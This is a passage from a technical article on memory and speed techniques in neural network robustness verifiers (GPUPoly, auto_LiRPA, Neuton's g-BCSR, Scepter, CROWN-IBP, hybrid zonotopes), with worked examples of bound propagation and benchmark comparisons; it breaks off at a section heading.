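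GPUPoly processes the rows and the earlier layer's channels in parallel, and loops over positions and filter entries one after another. Coefficients for neighbouring channels are next to each other in memory, so neighbouring threads use neighbouring addresses. Each thread has its own pair of row and channel, so no two threads add to the same entry.

### Residual branches

ResNet50 and similar networks are made of residual blocks. A block sends its input along two branches, often a few convolutional layers and a shortcut that skips them, and adds the results. GPUPoly backsubstitutes through each branch separately and adds the two sets of coefficients where the branches split. The sets can differ in size, so GPUPoly has to line them up before adding. For example, a branch with two 3 × 3 layers of stride 1 gives a 5 × 5 square of positions, while a plain shortcut gives a single position.

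Adding the two branches' coefficients before inserting numbers keeps the relation between the branches. Suppose the small example network had a shortcut from x₁ and computed q = y − x₁ − 2. Backsubstitution gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 along one branch and exactly −x₁ along the other. The coefficients of x₁ cancel, which leaves q ≤ 2 − 2 = 0. Bounding the branches separately would give q ≤ 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The true maximum of q is −1.

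LeCates and Wu (2026) describe two further precautions for such networks in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their program, Luna, substitutes a layer's neurons only after the coefficients from every path have arrived at that layer. It also sends constants down only one path. If the constant −2 in the example travelled along both branches, the program would count it twice and report the false bound q ≤ −2.

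### Processing rows in chunks

Dependence sets alone do not always make the bounds fit in GPU memory. In VGG-16, a neuron in the last convolutional layer can depend on a square of 194 × 194 positions in the first layer, which has 64 channels. Its bound over that layer then has 2.4 million coefficients, which take up 9.6 MB. Storing the bounds for all 100,352 neurons in the last convolutional layer at once would take about 967 GB.

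The rows don't depend on one another, however, so the program can process them in chunks. A thousand rows take 9.6 GB at that layer. GPUPoly copies selected rows into a smaller matrix when it drops the rows of stable ReLUs, and it uses the same smaller matrix for chunks. To drop rows in parallel, each thread marks one row with 1 if the analysis still needs it and 0 if not. The running total of the marks at each kept row is that row's new position. For example, the marks 1, 0, 1, 1 have running totals 1, 1, 2, 3, so the first, third and fourth rows move to positions 1, 2 and 3. Another array records where each row came from.

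Chunking lowers peak memory but doesn't change the number of multiplications. Very small chunks would have too few rows to keep the GPU's threads busy.

### Patches in auto_LiRPA

Müller and colleagues argued that general frameworks such as PyTorch cannot exploit these patterns of zeros, and reported that standard GPU implementations ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons. But auto_LiRPA, a PyTorch library that automatically computes CROWN and DeepPoly bounds for networks of many shapes, had already begun to exploit them. According to its README, it added memory-efficient GPU bounds for convolutional layers in October 2020, some months before GPUPoly was published.

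The library stores convolutional coefficients as patches. A patch holds the coefficients of one bound over one window, and the stride and padding determine where in the layer it belongs. A patch is mathematically the same block of numbers as in GPUPoly, but it also has the form of a small image with several channels. PyTorch's transposed convolution turns an image of width W into one of width (W − 1)s + f, which is the recurrence for dependence sets. A program can therefore pass thousands of patches through a layer as a batch of small images, without custom GPU code, and PyTorch still computes the gradients.

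Patches rely on a regular layout. If an operation rearranges neurons or connects each one to the whole previous layer, the coefficients in a row may no longer fit in one small window. MathWorks' documentation describes two modes for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds. The default, "patches", is efficient but may not support every architecture, while "matrix" is slow but supports more architectures.

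### Blocks with different patterns

Convolution is only one source of zeros. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents generalized block compressed sparse representation (g-BCSR), a format meant to cover all the patterns of zeros that arise in these analyses. It is used in Neuton, a compiler that generates analysers.

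A g-BCSR tensor (a matrix or higher-dimensional array) consists of an overall shape, a list of blocks with their starting positions, and one default value for every entry outside the blocks. The blocks line up with the network's layers and can differ in size. Each block has a type that describes its internal pattern, so the program stores only the numbers that the pattern doesn't determine. Older formats suit this structure less well because they either store a position for every entry or divide the matrix into equal-sized blocks.

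A small convolutional network from Singh and colleagues' paper on a later system, Scepter, shows the main types. It has seven inputs x₁ to x₇ in a row, five neurons h₁ to h₅, their ReLUs r₁ to r₅, and three outputs y₁ to y₃. Both convolutions use filters of width 3 and stride 1. The paper leaves the weights general, but this example uses (1, 1, 1) for the first filter and (1, 2, 1) for the second, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₁ = r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃. It also assumes that the lower lines of the five ReLUs have slopes 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

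The network has 20 neurons including its inputs, so a table of lower bounds for every neuron in terms of every other has 400 entries. In g-BCSR it takes 11 numbers in three blocks:

- a stencil block for the first convolution, which stores the three filter weights once and reuses them in all five rows
- a diagonal block for the ReLUs, which stores one slope per neuron
- another stencil block for the second convolution, which again stores three weights

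Backsubstituting the outputs then produces a window block. In terms of the ReLU outputs, all three rows have the coefficients (1, 2, 1), each shifted by one position. Multiplying by the slopes turns them into (1, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 0). The windows are still in the same places, but the rows no longer share their values, so Neuton uses a window block to store separate numbers for each row.

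Multiplying next by the first convolution widens the windows from 3 to 5. The rows become (1, 1, 2, 1, 1), (0, 2, 3, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 3, 2, 0), and the first row means y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + x₅. Storage has grown from 3 numbers to 9 and then to 15, while the dense matrices at these three stages would have 15, 15 and 21 entries.

Losing the shared values increases memory use far more in a real network. A window block stores a separate copy of the filter pattern for each output position, so on a 32 × 32 map it takes 1,024 times as much memory as a stencil block with the same windows. The first layer of ResNet50 has 112 × 112 positions and only 9,408 filter weights. It takes 38 kB as a stencil block and the 472 MB calculated earlier as a window block, which is 12,544 times as much.

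Fully connected layers and anything without a recognised pattern go into dense blocks, which store every entry. Another block type represents a slice repeated along one dimension, and a further type represents a single value repeated everywhere.

An analyser starts with no information about most neurons, so it sets their lower bounds to −∞ and their upper bounds to +∞. A format in which missing entries always mean zero would have to store all of those infinities, while g-BCSR stores one as the default value. A default of 0 can also save arithmetic, because adding it to a block of another tensor leaves the block unchanged, and multiplying the block by it gives zeros, which need no stored block. However, matrix multiplication with a non-zero default falls back on dense arithmetic.

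When blocks of two tensors partly overlap, the program can merge them into one larger block or split them into smaller ones. Merging may fill the larger block with zeros, while splitting creates more blocks to track. Singh and colleagues call making the best choice an open problem. Neuton splits overlapping blocks if they differ along at most one dimension and otherwise merges them.

### From rules for one neuron to tensor code

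Researchers usually define an abstract transformer for a single neuron, as the DeepPoly paper does, because the rule is easier to understand and prove sound that way. But an efficient program has to process a whole layer at once. Neuton automatically translates single-neuron rules into whole-layer operations. Users write the rules in ConstraintFlow, a small language for this purpose, and the eight analyses that Singh and colleagues tested take 11 to 67 lines each.

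Ordinary tensor libraries cannot do this safely by themselves, because the one-neuron rule doesn't specify how to line up the arrays. For example, there are two ways to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the list (1, 10). Multiplying each column by one entry of the list gives rows (1, 20) and (3, 40), while multiplying each row by one entry gives (1, 2) and (30, 40). Both run without an error, but only one matches the rule, and the other could produce unsound bounds. Neuton therefore records, for every value in the program, the dimensions it stores and how many times each would have to repeat to cover the whole layer. It uses these records to insert the right repetitions and sums.

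For a layer of m neurons in a network of n neurons, a literal translation of backsubstitution repeats the coefficients and the stored bounds until each fills an m × n × n array, multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, and sums along one dimension. With m = 500 and n = 3,000, each array has 4.5 billion entries and takes 18 GB. Neuton detects this sequence of operations and replaces it with a single matrix product, whose result has 500 × 3,000 entries and takes 6 MB.

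The rule that chooses a bound by the sign of a coefficient w takes extra steps to compile because it contains a condition. Neuton first rewrites the condition as b times the first case plus (1 − b) times the second, where b is 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise. It then replaces b·w with max(0, w) and (1 − b)·w with min(0, w). These steps produce the matrices M⁺ and M⁻ of the hand derivation from a rule about one neuron. Neuton doesn't rewrite a condition this way if either case contains a division, because the arithmetic form evaluates both cases and could divide by zero.

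Singh and colleagues prove that the generated program gives every neuron the same abstract value as the original rule would. A soundness proof for the rule therefore also applies to the program, provided the underlying tensor operations are correct. They also tested the two memory-saving steps on a CPU machine. Without g-BCSR, peak memory rose by a factor of 8.6, and without the replacements, the analyses based on backsubstitution needed 31 to 130 times as much memory.

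### Working out the shapes in advance

Neuton's generality adds work while the analysis runs. Before each operation, the CPU has to find the blocks that meet, work out the type and position of the result, and choose the code for the GPU to run. If a choice depends on numbers that the GPU is still computing, the CPU has to wait for them, and then the GPU has to wait for the CPU. The program repeats this work for every new input region, even when the network hasn't changed.

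Most of these choices don't depend on the values inside the blocks. In the small convolutional network, multiplying a stencil block of width 3 by a diagonal block always gives a window block of width 3. Multiplying that by another stencil block of width 3 always gives one of width (3 − 1) × 1 + 3 = 5. The filter weights and slopes affect only the values inside these blocks.

Scepter, which Singh and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses this to split Neuton's work into two stages. It separates each tensor into a descriptor, which holds the shape, default value, block positions and block types, and a payload, which holds the numbers. The first stage runs the whole analysis on descriptors alone. Each operation produces the descriptor of its result, which is all the next operation needs, and Scepter records the numerical code to run later. In the example, it completes this stage for both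 multiplications before it has any weights.

In the second stage, the recorded code runs on actual weights and input regions. It remains valid as long as the analysis, the architecture, the number format, and the input and batch shapes stay the same, so a user can retrain the network or analyse thousands of smaller regions without repeating the first stage.

The rule for choosing which neurons to replace during backsubstitution first had to change. Neuton's loop replaces only neurons with non-zero coefficients. With the slopes chosen above, the three outputs have non-zero coefficients only on h₁, h₃ and h₄, so the loop would leave out h₂ and h₅. Other slopes would give a different list, and Scepter doesn't have the slopes in its first stage, so it follows the network's connections and replaces all five neurons every time. The two extra replacements multiply an expression by zero, so they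 don't change the bound.

With this approach, Scepter treats a connection as part of the architecture even if its weight is zero, so setting most of a network's weights to zero does not reduce the memory it needs.

In some analyses, larger choices also depend on numerical values. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, keeps the interval bounds of neurons whose ReLUs are already stable and backsubstitutes only the others. The weights and the region determine which neurons are stable, so Scepter leaves that decision in the generated program and prepares the code before and after it.

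Having the full sequence of operations in advance also saves memory, because a compiler can combine neighbouring operations so that their intermediate results never need storing. Scepter can also process independent groups of neurons one after another, as GPUPoly does with its chunks, and free the large tensors between groups. On the networks that both Scepter and Neuton completed, Scepter's peak GPU memory was lower by an average factor of 2.6.

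Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the generated specialised program returns the same bounds as the general one for all weights and input regions on which both are well defined. The main conditions are that the network has finitely many layers and no cycles, and that descriptors alone determine which operations run. Scepter is therefore as precise as the same analysis in Neuton. The specialised program's bounds are sound only if the general program's bounds are. The theorem does not cover rounding errors, which may differ between the two programs because a compiler that combines operations may change the order of floating-point additions.

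### Deeper networks and fully connected layers

All four systems save the most memory when windows are small compared with the layer, and windows grow at every step back through the network. With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, the width increases by 2 per layer. With stride 2, it roughly doubles, from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31. Pooling layers, which halve the image's width and height, count as filters of width 2 and stride 2. The recurrence gives the following widths for a neuron near the middle of VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

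| Bound written over | Width of the layer | Width of the window | Share of positions inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous convolutional layer | 14 | 3 | 5% |
| Output of the fourth pooling layer | 14 | 7 | 25% |
| Output of the third pooling layer | 28 | 20 | 51% |
| Output of the second pooling layer | 56 | 46 | 67% |
| Output of the first pooling layer | 112 | 96 | 73% |
| Input image | 224 | 196 | 77% |

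By the time the bound reaches the pixels, storing only the window saves less than a quarter of the memory, compared with 99.9% in the first layer of ResNet50. The savings shrink sooner on small images. On a 32 × 32 image, sixteen layers of 3 × 3 filters with stride 1 give a window of width 33, which is wider than the image. Scepter's window blocks reserve space for the full window, including any part outside the image, so a dense block would be smaller once the window is wider than the image.

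A neuron in a fully connected layer depends on every neuron of the previous layer, so its dependence set contains all neurons of every earlier layer. GPUPoly uses dense matrix multiplication for these layers, and g-BCSR uses dense blocks. In a network with only fully connected layers of similar size, dense matrices are not much of a problem, because a coefficient matrix between two layers is about as large as a weight matrix, which the GPU has to store anyway.

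Memory becomes a problem when fully connected layers follow large convolutional ones, as in VGG-16. Its first fully connected layer has 4,096 neurons and a weight matrix of 411 MB. Expressing the bounds on those neurons in terms of the 3.2 million neurons of the first convolutional layer takes 53 GB. The network's structure doesn't force any of these coefficients to be zero, so only working in chunks or bounding fewer neurons can reduce the memory needed.

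## Ways of combining interval and polyhedral bounds

An analyser can save memory and multiplications by using interval bounds wherever they are good enough, so that it backsubstitutes fewer neurons. On a poster about GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues describe intervals as approximate on affine layers but exact on ReLUs, because applying a ReLU to both ends of an interval gives the range of its outputs. The reverse is true of polyhedral bounds, which also take about n²N³ operations for n layers of N neurons each, compared with about nN² for an interval pass.

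*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes another abstract interpreter, mentions combining domains to gain precision when the result is too loose. Methods that combine interval and polyhedral bounds usually start from the more precise polyhedral analysis instead, and use intervals to reduce the computation it requires.

A different input region for the small example network shows why this can work. Let x₁ lie in [1, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]:

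- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ each lie in [0, 3], so both ReLUs are stable
- with intervals alone, r₁ and r₂ each lie in [0, 3], so y lies in [0, 6]
- with one backward pass from y, r₁ = h₁ and r₂ = h₂, so y = 2x₁, which lies in [2, 4]

The interval bound y ≤ 6 is loose, but the intervals for h₁ and h₂ are tight enough to show that both ReLUs are always on. The analyser then only has to pass one row back from y. The result is exact because neither ReLU needs to be approximated.

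### Early termination

GPUPoly applies this idea to every hidden layer. Müller and colleagues call the method early termination, and Singh and colleagues, in their work on Scepter, call the resulting analysis BoxPoly. The libraries auto_LiRPA and Luna also offer it. In GPUPoly it works as follows:

1. A forward interval pass gives every neuron a first l and u.
2. At the next ReLU layer, GPUPoly copies the rows of the unstable neurons into a smaller matrix and backsubstitutes only those. The stable neurons keep their interval bounds.
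3. On the way back, GPUPoly regularly recomputes the numeric bounds and drops any row whose neuron turns out to be stable.
4. GPUPoly stores the new bounds, reruns the interval pass on the later layers, and returns to step 2.

The rerun in step 4 can make later neurons stable before the analysis reaches them. Suppose we extend the example network, on its original region, with g = y − 3.5 and z = max(0, g). (This z replaces the earlier neuron r₁ − r₂.) The first interval pass gives y ≤ 4, so g lies in [−3.5, 0.5] and its ReLU is unstable. Backsubstitution gives g ≤ 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the ReLU is always off. The new interval pass then uses z = 0 instead of [0, 0.5] to bound later neurons.

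Rerunning the interval pass after every layer takes at most about n²N² operations in total, a factor of N fewer than the worst case for backsubstitution. An analyser therefore loses little time even if the intervals never find a stable neuron.

GPUPoly analyses one image at a time, whereas Scepter analyses a batch. Scepter's version of BoxPoly backsubstitutes a neuron for the whole batch if the neuron's ReLU is unstable for any image, which can reduce the savings considerably. If each neuron were unstable for 2% of images, independently of the others, a batch of 100 images would leave about 87% of the neurons to backsubstitute. Scepter also has to prepare its code for groups of a fixed size, so it fills an incomplete group by repeating the last neuron and discards the extra results.

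### Whether early termination loses precision

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly gives the same result as the original DeepPoly algorithm. The main reason is that the polyhedral bounds of a stable ReLU don't depend on how tight l and u are. A ReLU that is always on has r = h whether l is 0 or 100, so backsubstituting such a neuron would tighten l and u without changing its polyhedral bounds.

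The argument extends to the whole network one layer at a time. Suppose analyses with and without early termination use the same lines for every ReLU up to some layer. At the next layer, both backsubstitute the neurons that interval bounds do not prove stable. Their coefficient matrices are the same, so they compute the same l and u and therefore the same lines. For the other neurons, early termination uses the exact expression, which full backsubstitution cannot improve.

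This argument assumes that the analyser substitutes numeric bounds only at the input layer, as Neuton's version of DeepPoly does. GPUPoly also computes a candidate bound at every layer during backsubstitution, and those candidates use the stored bounds l and u of stable neurons. Early termination leaves these stored bounds looser, so it can lose precision if the best candidate comes from an intermediate layer.

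A small extension of the network shows such a loss. Let x₁ lie in [1, 2] again, let k = r₁ − r₂ + 1, and let the output be t = max(0, y) + max(0, k).

- The interval [0, 6] for y is enough to show that its ReLU is always on, so early termination keeps it. Full backsubstitution would tighten it to [2, 4].
- Backsubstitution gives k = 2x₂ + 1, which lies in [−1, 3]. Its ReLU is unstable, and DeepPoly chooses the lower line with slope 1.
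- Inserting numbers directly after these two ReLUs gives t ≥ 2 + 0 = 2 with full backsubstitution, but only t ≥ 0 + 0 = 0 with early termination.
- Continuing to the inputs gives t ≥ 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 ≥ 1 in both cases.

Full backsubstitution proves t ≥ 2, the true minimum, while early termination proves only t ≥ 1. So the claim that the results are identical holds for bounds taken at the inputs, but not always for the best candidate over all layers.

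Adding intervals can also give tighter bounds than an analysis that substitutes numbers only at the inputs. For example, at the jump in DeepPoly's relaxation slope described earlier, backsubstitution gives y a lower bound of about −2, while the interval pass gives 0. With early termination, a ReLU applied to y would be stable instead of unstable.

### CROWN-IBP

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses interval bounds for every hidden neuron, including the unstable ones. It computes these bounds in one forward pass, uses them to set the lines that bound each ReLU, and then passes only the output rows back to the inputs.

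For the earlier network with six layers of 500 neurons, this takes about 16.5 million multiplications, roughly 230 times fewer than a full polyhedral analysis. CROWN-IBP also never stores a coefficient matrix with a row for each hidden neuron. Such matrices are the main use of memory in a full analysis.

With x₁ in [1, 2], CROWN-IBP gives the exact bound y ≤ 4, because the single backward pass in the first calculation is all it needs. It gives up precision when intervals leave a ReLU unstable that better bounds would have shown to be stable. On the original region, the three methods give different bounds for z = max(0, y − 3.5):

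- Intervals give y ≤ 4, so z ≤ 0.5.
- CROWN-IBP draws the upper line from l = −3.5 to u = 0.5. Its slope is 0.5/4 = 1/8, so z ≤ (g + 3.5)/8 = y/8. Passing this back to the inputs gives z ≤ (x₁ + 2)/8 ≤ 0.375.
- Full backsubstitution first bounds g by −0.5, so z = 0.

The backward pass of CROWN-IBP contains the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which would be enough to prove z = 0. But the analyser has already computed the linear relaxation of z from the looser bound y ≤ 4, and the method never revises it.

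If the input region is a box, the intervals in the first hidden layer are exact, because each neuron there is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently. With a single hidden layer, CROWN-IBP therefore gives the same output bounds as full backsubstitution. In deeper networks, there are more and more relations between neurons that the intervals do not capture, so the intervals become wider and the linear relaxations built from them become looser.

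CROWN-IBP has a practical advantage over BoxPoly on a GPU. Whether it backsubstitutes a neuron depends only on the neuron's layer, so a program can plan all its matrix shapes in advance.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, present abstract transformers that balance efficiency with precision for their training system, DiffAI. One of its domains, the hybrid zonotope, combines intervals with a zonotope rather than with polyhedral bounds. It describes neuron i as

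cᵢ + (row i of G)ε + ρᵢβᵢ,

where the noise variables in ε are shared by all neurons and βᵢ, also between −1 and 1, belongs to neuron i alone. An affine layer updates the three parts separately:

c′ = Wc + b, G′ = WG and ρ′ = |W|ρ.

The first two formulas are the zonotope rule, and the third is the interval rule for radii. The description is an ordinary zonotope if ρ is zero everywhere, and a set of intervals if G is zero everywhere.

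A stable ReLU either keeps all three parts or sets them to zero, so it loses no precision. For an unstable ReLU, the simplest rule replaces the neuron with the interval [0, u]. A more precise rule uses the two parallel lines of DeepZ, but adds the uncertainty between them to ρᵢ instead of creating a new shared noise variable. Neither rule adds columns to G. For a 32 × 32 colour image, G has 3,072 columns throughout the network, while an ordinary zonotope with 20,000 unstable ReLUs would have 23,072 by the end.

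The saving can make bounds in later layers less precise, because errors in separate βᵢ can no longer cancel. The earlier neuron s = y − (r₁ − r₂) = 2r₂ lies in [0, 4] on the original region. DeepZ gives 1 + ε₁ − ε₂ + ε₄, which lies in [−2, 4], because the error from r₁ cancels. With the more precise ReLU rule, the hybrid zonotope has the same centre and the same coefficients for ε₁ and ε₂, but the interval parts of y and r₁ − r₂ each have radius 1. Subtracting r₁ − r₂ from y adds these radii, so the bound on s is [−3, 5].

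*A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) introduces abstract layers in a later version of DiffAI, giving developers more control over the trade-off between the precision and scalability of the analysis.

### SkipPoly, ReuseCert and ZID

Singh and colleagues used Neuton to run three more variants. They designed two of these, SkipPoly and ZID. An earlier paper had specified the third, ReuseCert, but nobody had run it on a real network.

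SkipPoly changes the order of the calculation without changing its result. DeepPoly passes a coefficient matrix M through a ReLU layer and then through the affine layer before it, which gives (M⁺D + M⁻Λ)W. SkipPoly writes each ReLU's lines directly over the neurons two layers back. It stores the products DW and ΛW, and then computes

M⁺(DW) + M⁻(ΛW).

The two expressions are equal, so SkipPoly loses no precision in exact arithmetic. In the example, it stores r₁ ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 and r₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1, and adding these bounds gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 in a single step.

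Taking fewer steps does not always save time. In a convolutional layer, multiplying by the slopes in D removes the weight sharing of W, so a program has to store DW as a much larger window block. This may help explain why SkipPoly is faster than DeepPoly on some networks and slower on others.

ReuseCert saves the expressions that backsubstitution produces and reuses them in later layers, so once it has expressed a neuron's bounds over the inputs, it doesn't pass through the earlier layers again. This takes only about nN³ operations, like the forward analysis described earlier, but it loses the same cancellation, so it gives s ≤ 5 where full backsubstitution gives s ≤ 4. If all ReLUs are stable, the saved expressions are exact and ReuseCert loses no precision.

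ZID is named after the three analyses it uses: zonotopes (DeepZ) in the early layers, intervals in the middle layers, and DeepPoly in the last layer. Like CROWN-IBP, it passes only the last layer's bounds back through the whole network, but it draws the lines in the early layers from tighter bounds. In the extended example, a zonotope for y gives y ≤ 3, so an analysis that still uses zonotopes at g gets z = 0, where CROWN-IBP gets 0.375. In deeper networks, ZID can still lose precision in the layers where it uses intervals.

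Singh and colleagues also define a family of analyses, DeepPolyₚ, that stop backsubstitution after p layers and insert the numeric bounds stored there. The analysis is close to interval analysis when p = 0 and is full DeepPoly when p equals the network's depth. The best p depends on where cancellation happens. In the small network, only the full depth improves on the interval bound y ≤ 4.

### Limits of the bounds themselves

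Even without shortcuts, interval and polyhedral analyses cannot prove every true property. How much precision interval analysis loses depends on how a network computes its function. With x₁ in [1, 2], the example network computes y = 2x₁, but interval analysis gives y ≤ 6. If a single neuron computed 2x₁, the same analysis would give the exact upper bound of 4. Training can therefore make a network easier to analyse with intervals.

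Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ are also limited because they approximate each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input h. A linear program, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, can use the upper line and both lower lines, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h, for every ReLU at once. Its bound is at least as tight as any obtained by choosing one lower line per ReLU.

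On the original region of the example, even this linear program gives only y ≤ 3. The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with r₁ = r₂ = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and gives y = 3, although the real network gives y = 2 there. The intervals [−2, 2] for h₁ and h₂ are already exact, so tighter hidden-layer bounds would not help. No method of this kind can prove the true property y ≤ 2.5 without splitting the region.

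Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) study this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* and show that it applies to a broad family of existing methods. They also solved the linear programs exactly for image classifiers, which took more than 22 CPU-years, but this closed little of the gap between the robustness that faster verifiers could prove and the upper bound found by attacks.

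Researchers have since found ways past the barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) bounds each ReLU over the separate inputs of its weighted sum instead of over h alone. In the example, this allows the constraints r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Both are sound because x₁ is at most 1, and adding them gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) bounds small groups of ReLUs jointly, which can give r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2 directly. Both methods need more computation than DeepPoly because they have many more possible constraints than its two lines per ReLU.

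Changing the network cannot always remove the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2024) proves that no ReLU network can compute the maximum of two inputs in a form that single-neuron relaxations analyse exactly.

### Unstable neurons and running time

The running time of CROWN-IBP depends mainly on the network's architecture, because the method always backsubstitutes the same rows. The running time of early termination also depends on the weights and the input region. If 2% of the neurons in the network with six layers of 500 are unstable, only about 10 rows per layer need backsubstitution. The hidden layers then take about 75 million multiplications instead of 3.8 billion, and the interval passes add about 10 million in total. If nearly every neuron is unstable, early termination saves almost nothing.

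Training strongly affects this share. DiffAI and CROWN-IBP penalise loose bounds during training, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Müller and colleagues report that such networks have relatively few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly analyses them orders of magnitude faster than normally trained ones. Another common method trains on altered images found by an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). This makes networks harder to fool but doesn't directly narrow the intervals, and on PGD-trained networks GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly without early termination.

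Running times can also vary widely between images on the same network. On networks trained for provable robustness, the intervals show whether most ReLUs are active or inactive for the majority of images, and GPUPoly finishes quickly. For a small number of images, the intervals leave many ReLUs undecided, and the analysis can take orders of magnitude longer than the median.

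## Benchmark comparisons of speed and precision

Running times vary so much between networks, and even between images, that a benchmark result means little unless the networks, the radius ε and the hardware are specified. Most published tests in this field use classifiers for MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

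### GPUPoly against DeepPoly on a CPU

In 2021, Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the CPU version of DeepPoly on the first 500 test images of each dataset, leaving out images that the network misclassified. GPUPoly ran on a Tesla V100 GPU and DeepPoly on a 14-core Xeon processor. On each network, the two programs proved the same number of images robust, so they differed only in speed. The times are medians per image.

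| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Images proved | DeepPoly (CPU) | GPUPoly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 334 of 493 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 916 |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,000 | normal | 8/255 | 428 of 495 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,019 |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | 3,010 | normal | 1/500 | 219 of 282 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,866 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,000 | DiffAI | 3/10 | 441 of 487 | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,300 |
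| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 127 of 226 | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,100 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 138 of 232 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,100 |

Müller and colleagues report in their text a speedup of up to 250 times on normally trained networks, but the medians in their table give speedups of 916 to 1,866 times.

These ratios combine the effect of the GPU with those of two other changes. GPUPoly stores coefficients as dense blocks instead of index lists, and it uses early termination, which the CPU version lacked. Comparing two of the MNIST networks gives a rough estimate of the effect of early termination. ConvSuper took 23 times as long as ConvBig on the CPU, but 495 times as long in GPUPoly. GPUPoly skips most of the backsubstitution on the DiffAI-trained ConvBig, while the CPU version performs all of it on both networks. Early termination therefore probably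 accounts for most of the extra factor of 22. That leaves a factor of about 1,000 for the GPU and the data layout together.

### GPUPoly against CROWN-IBP

Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, running both on the V100 with all 10,000 test images from each dataset. On the three normally trained networks, GPUPoly verified 20,695 of the 25,352 correctly classified images (82%), while CROWN-IBP verified none. Both methods pass the output rows back to the inputs, so nearly all of this difference must come from the bounds on the hidden neurons.

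The gap was smaller on networks trained for provable robustness, and on some of them it almost disappeared.

| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.2 | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 |
| MNIST IBP_large_0.4 | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 |
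| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large_8_255 | CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

A more precise verifier adds little for a network trained to keep CROWN-IBP's bounds tight. The exception is IBP_large_0.2, for which CROWN-IBP failed to verify more than 3,000 images that GPUPoly verified. The test radius for this network was 0.258, which is larger than its training radius if the number in its name is that radius.

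CROWN-IBP was faster on all of these networks, taking 0.13 to 0.9 ms per image against 0.5 to 266 ms for GPUPoly. The text and the table again differ. In the text, CROWN-IBP is over 2,000 times faster on normally trained networks, but the largest ratio of medians in the table is 887, on ConvSuper.

On residual networks, by contrast, GPUPoly has shorter reported times than CROWN-IBP. For a DiffAI-trained ResNet34 with 967,000 neurons, Müller and colleagues report 34.5 ms for GPUPoly and 59 seconds for CROWN-IBP. The public CROWN-IBP code did not support residual networks, so they wrote their own version without batching and several other optimisations, and the 59 seconds reflects that code more than the method. When Singh and colleagues later tested Scepter, they ran CROWN-IBP with auto_LiRPA on a ResNet34 of the same size, and it took 0.57 seconds per image on a newer GPU.

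The comparison of how many images each method certified still holds, because those counts do not depend on the code's speed. On the ResNet34, CROWN-IBP certified 126 of 356 correctly classified images and GPUPoly certified 229. On two residual networks trained with PGD, CROWN-IBP certified none and GPUPoly certified 1,299 of 1,591.

The training method affected GPUPoly's speed more than the number of neurons did. GPUPoly took a median of 16.9 ms for a ResNet18 trained with DiffAI and 397 seconds for one trained with PGD, about 23,500 times as long. The DiffAI network was tested at a perturbation radius of 8/255, almost 16 times the 1/500 used for the PGD network. A larger radius usually makes more ReLUs unstable, so the gap would probably be wider at equal radii.

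DiffAI's advantage in speed came with a large loss of accuracy. Of the first 1,000 test images, the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 classified 372 correctly and the PGD-trained one 823. The abstract of the GPUPoly paper highlights the 34.5 ms proof for a network of a million neurons, but that network misclassified 644 of the 1,000 images.

### Eight analyses in one program

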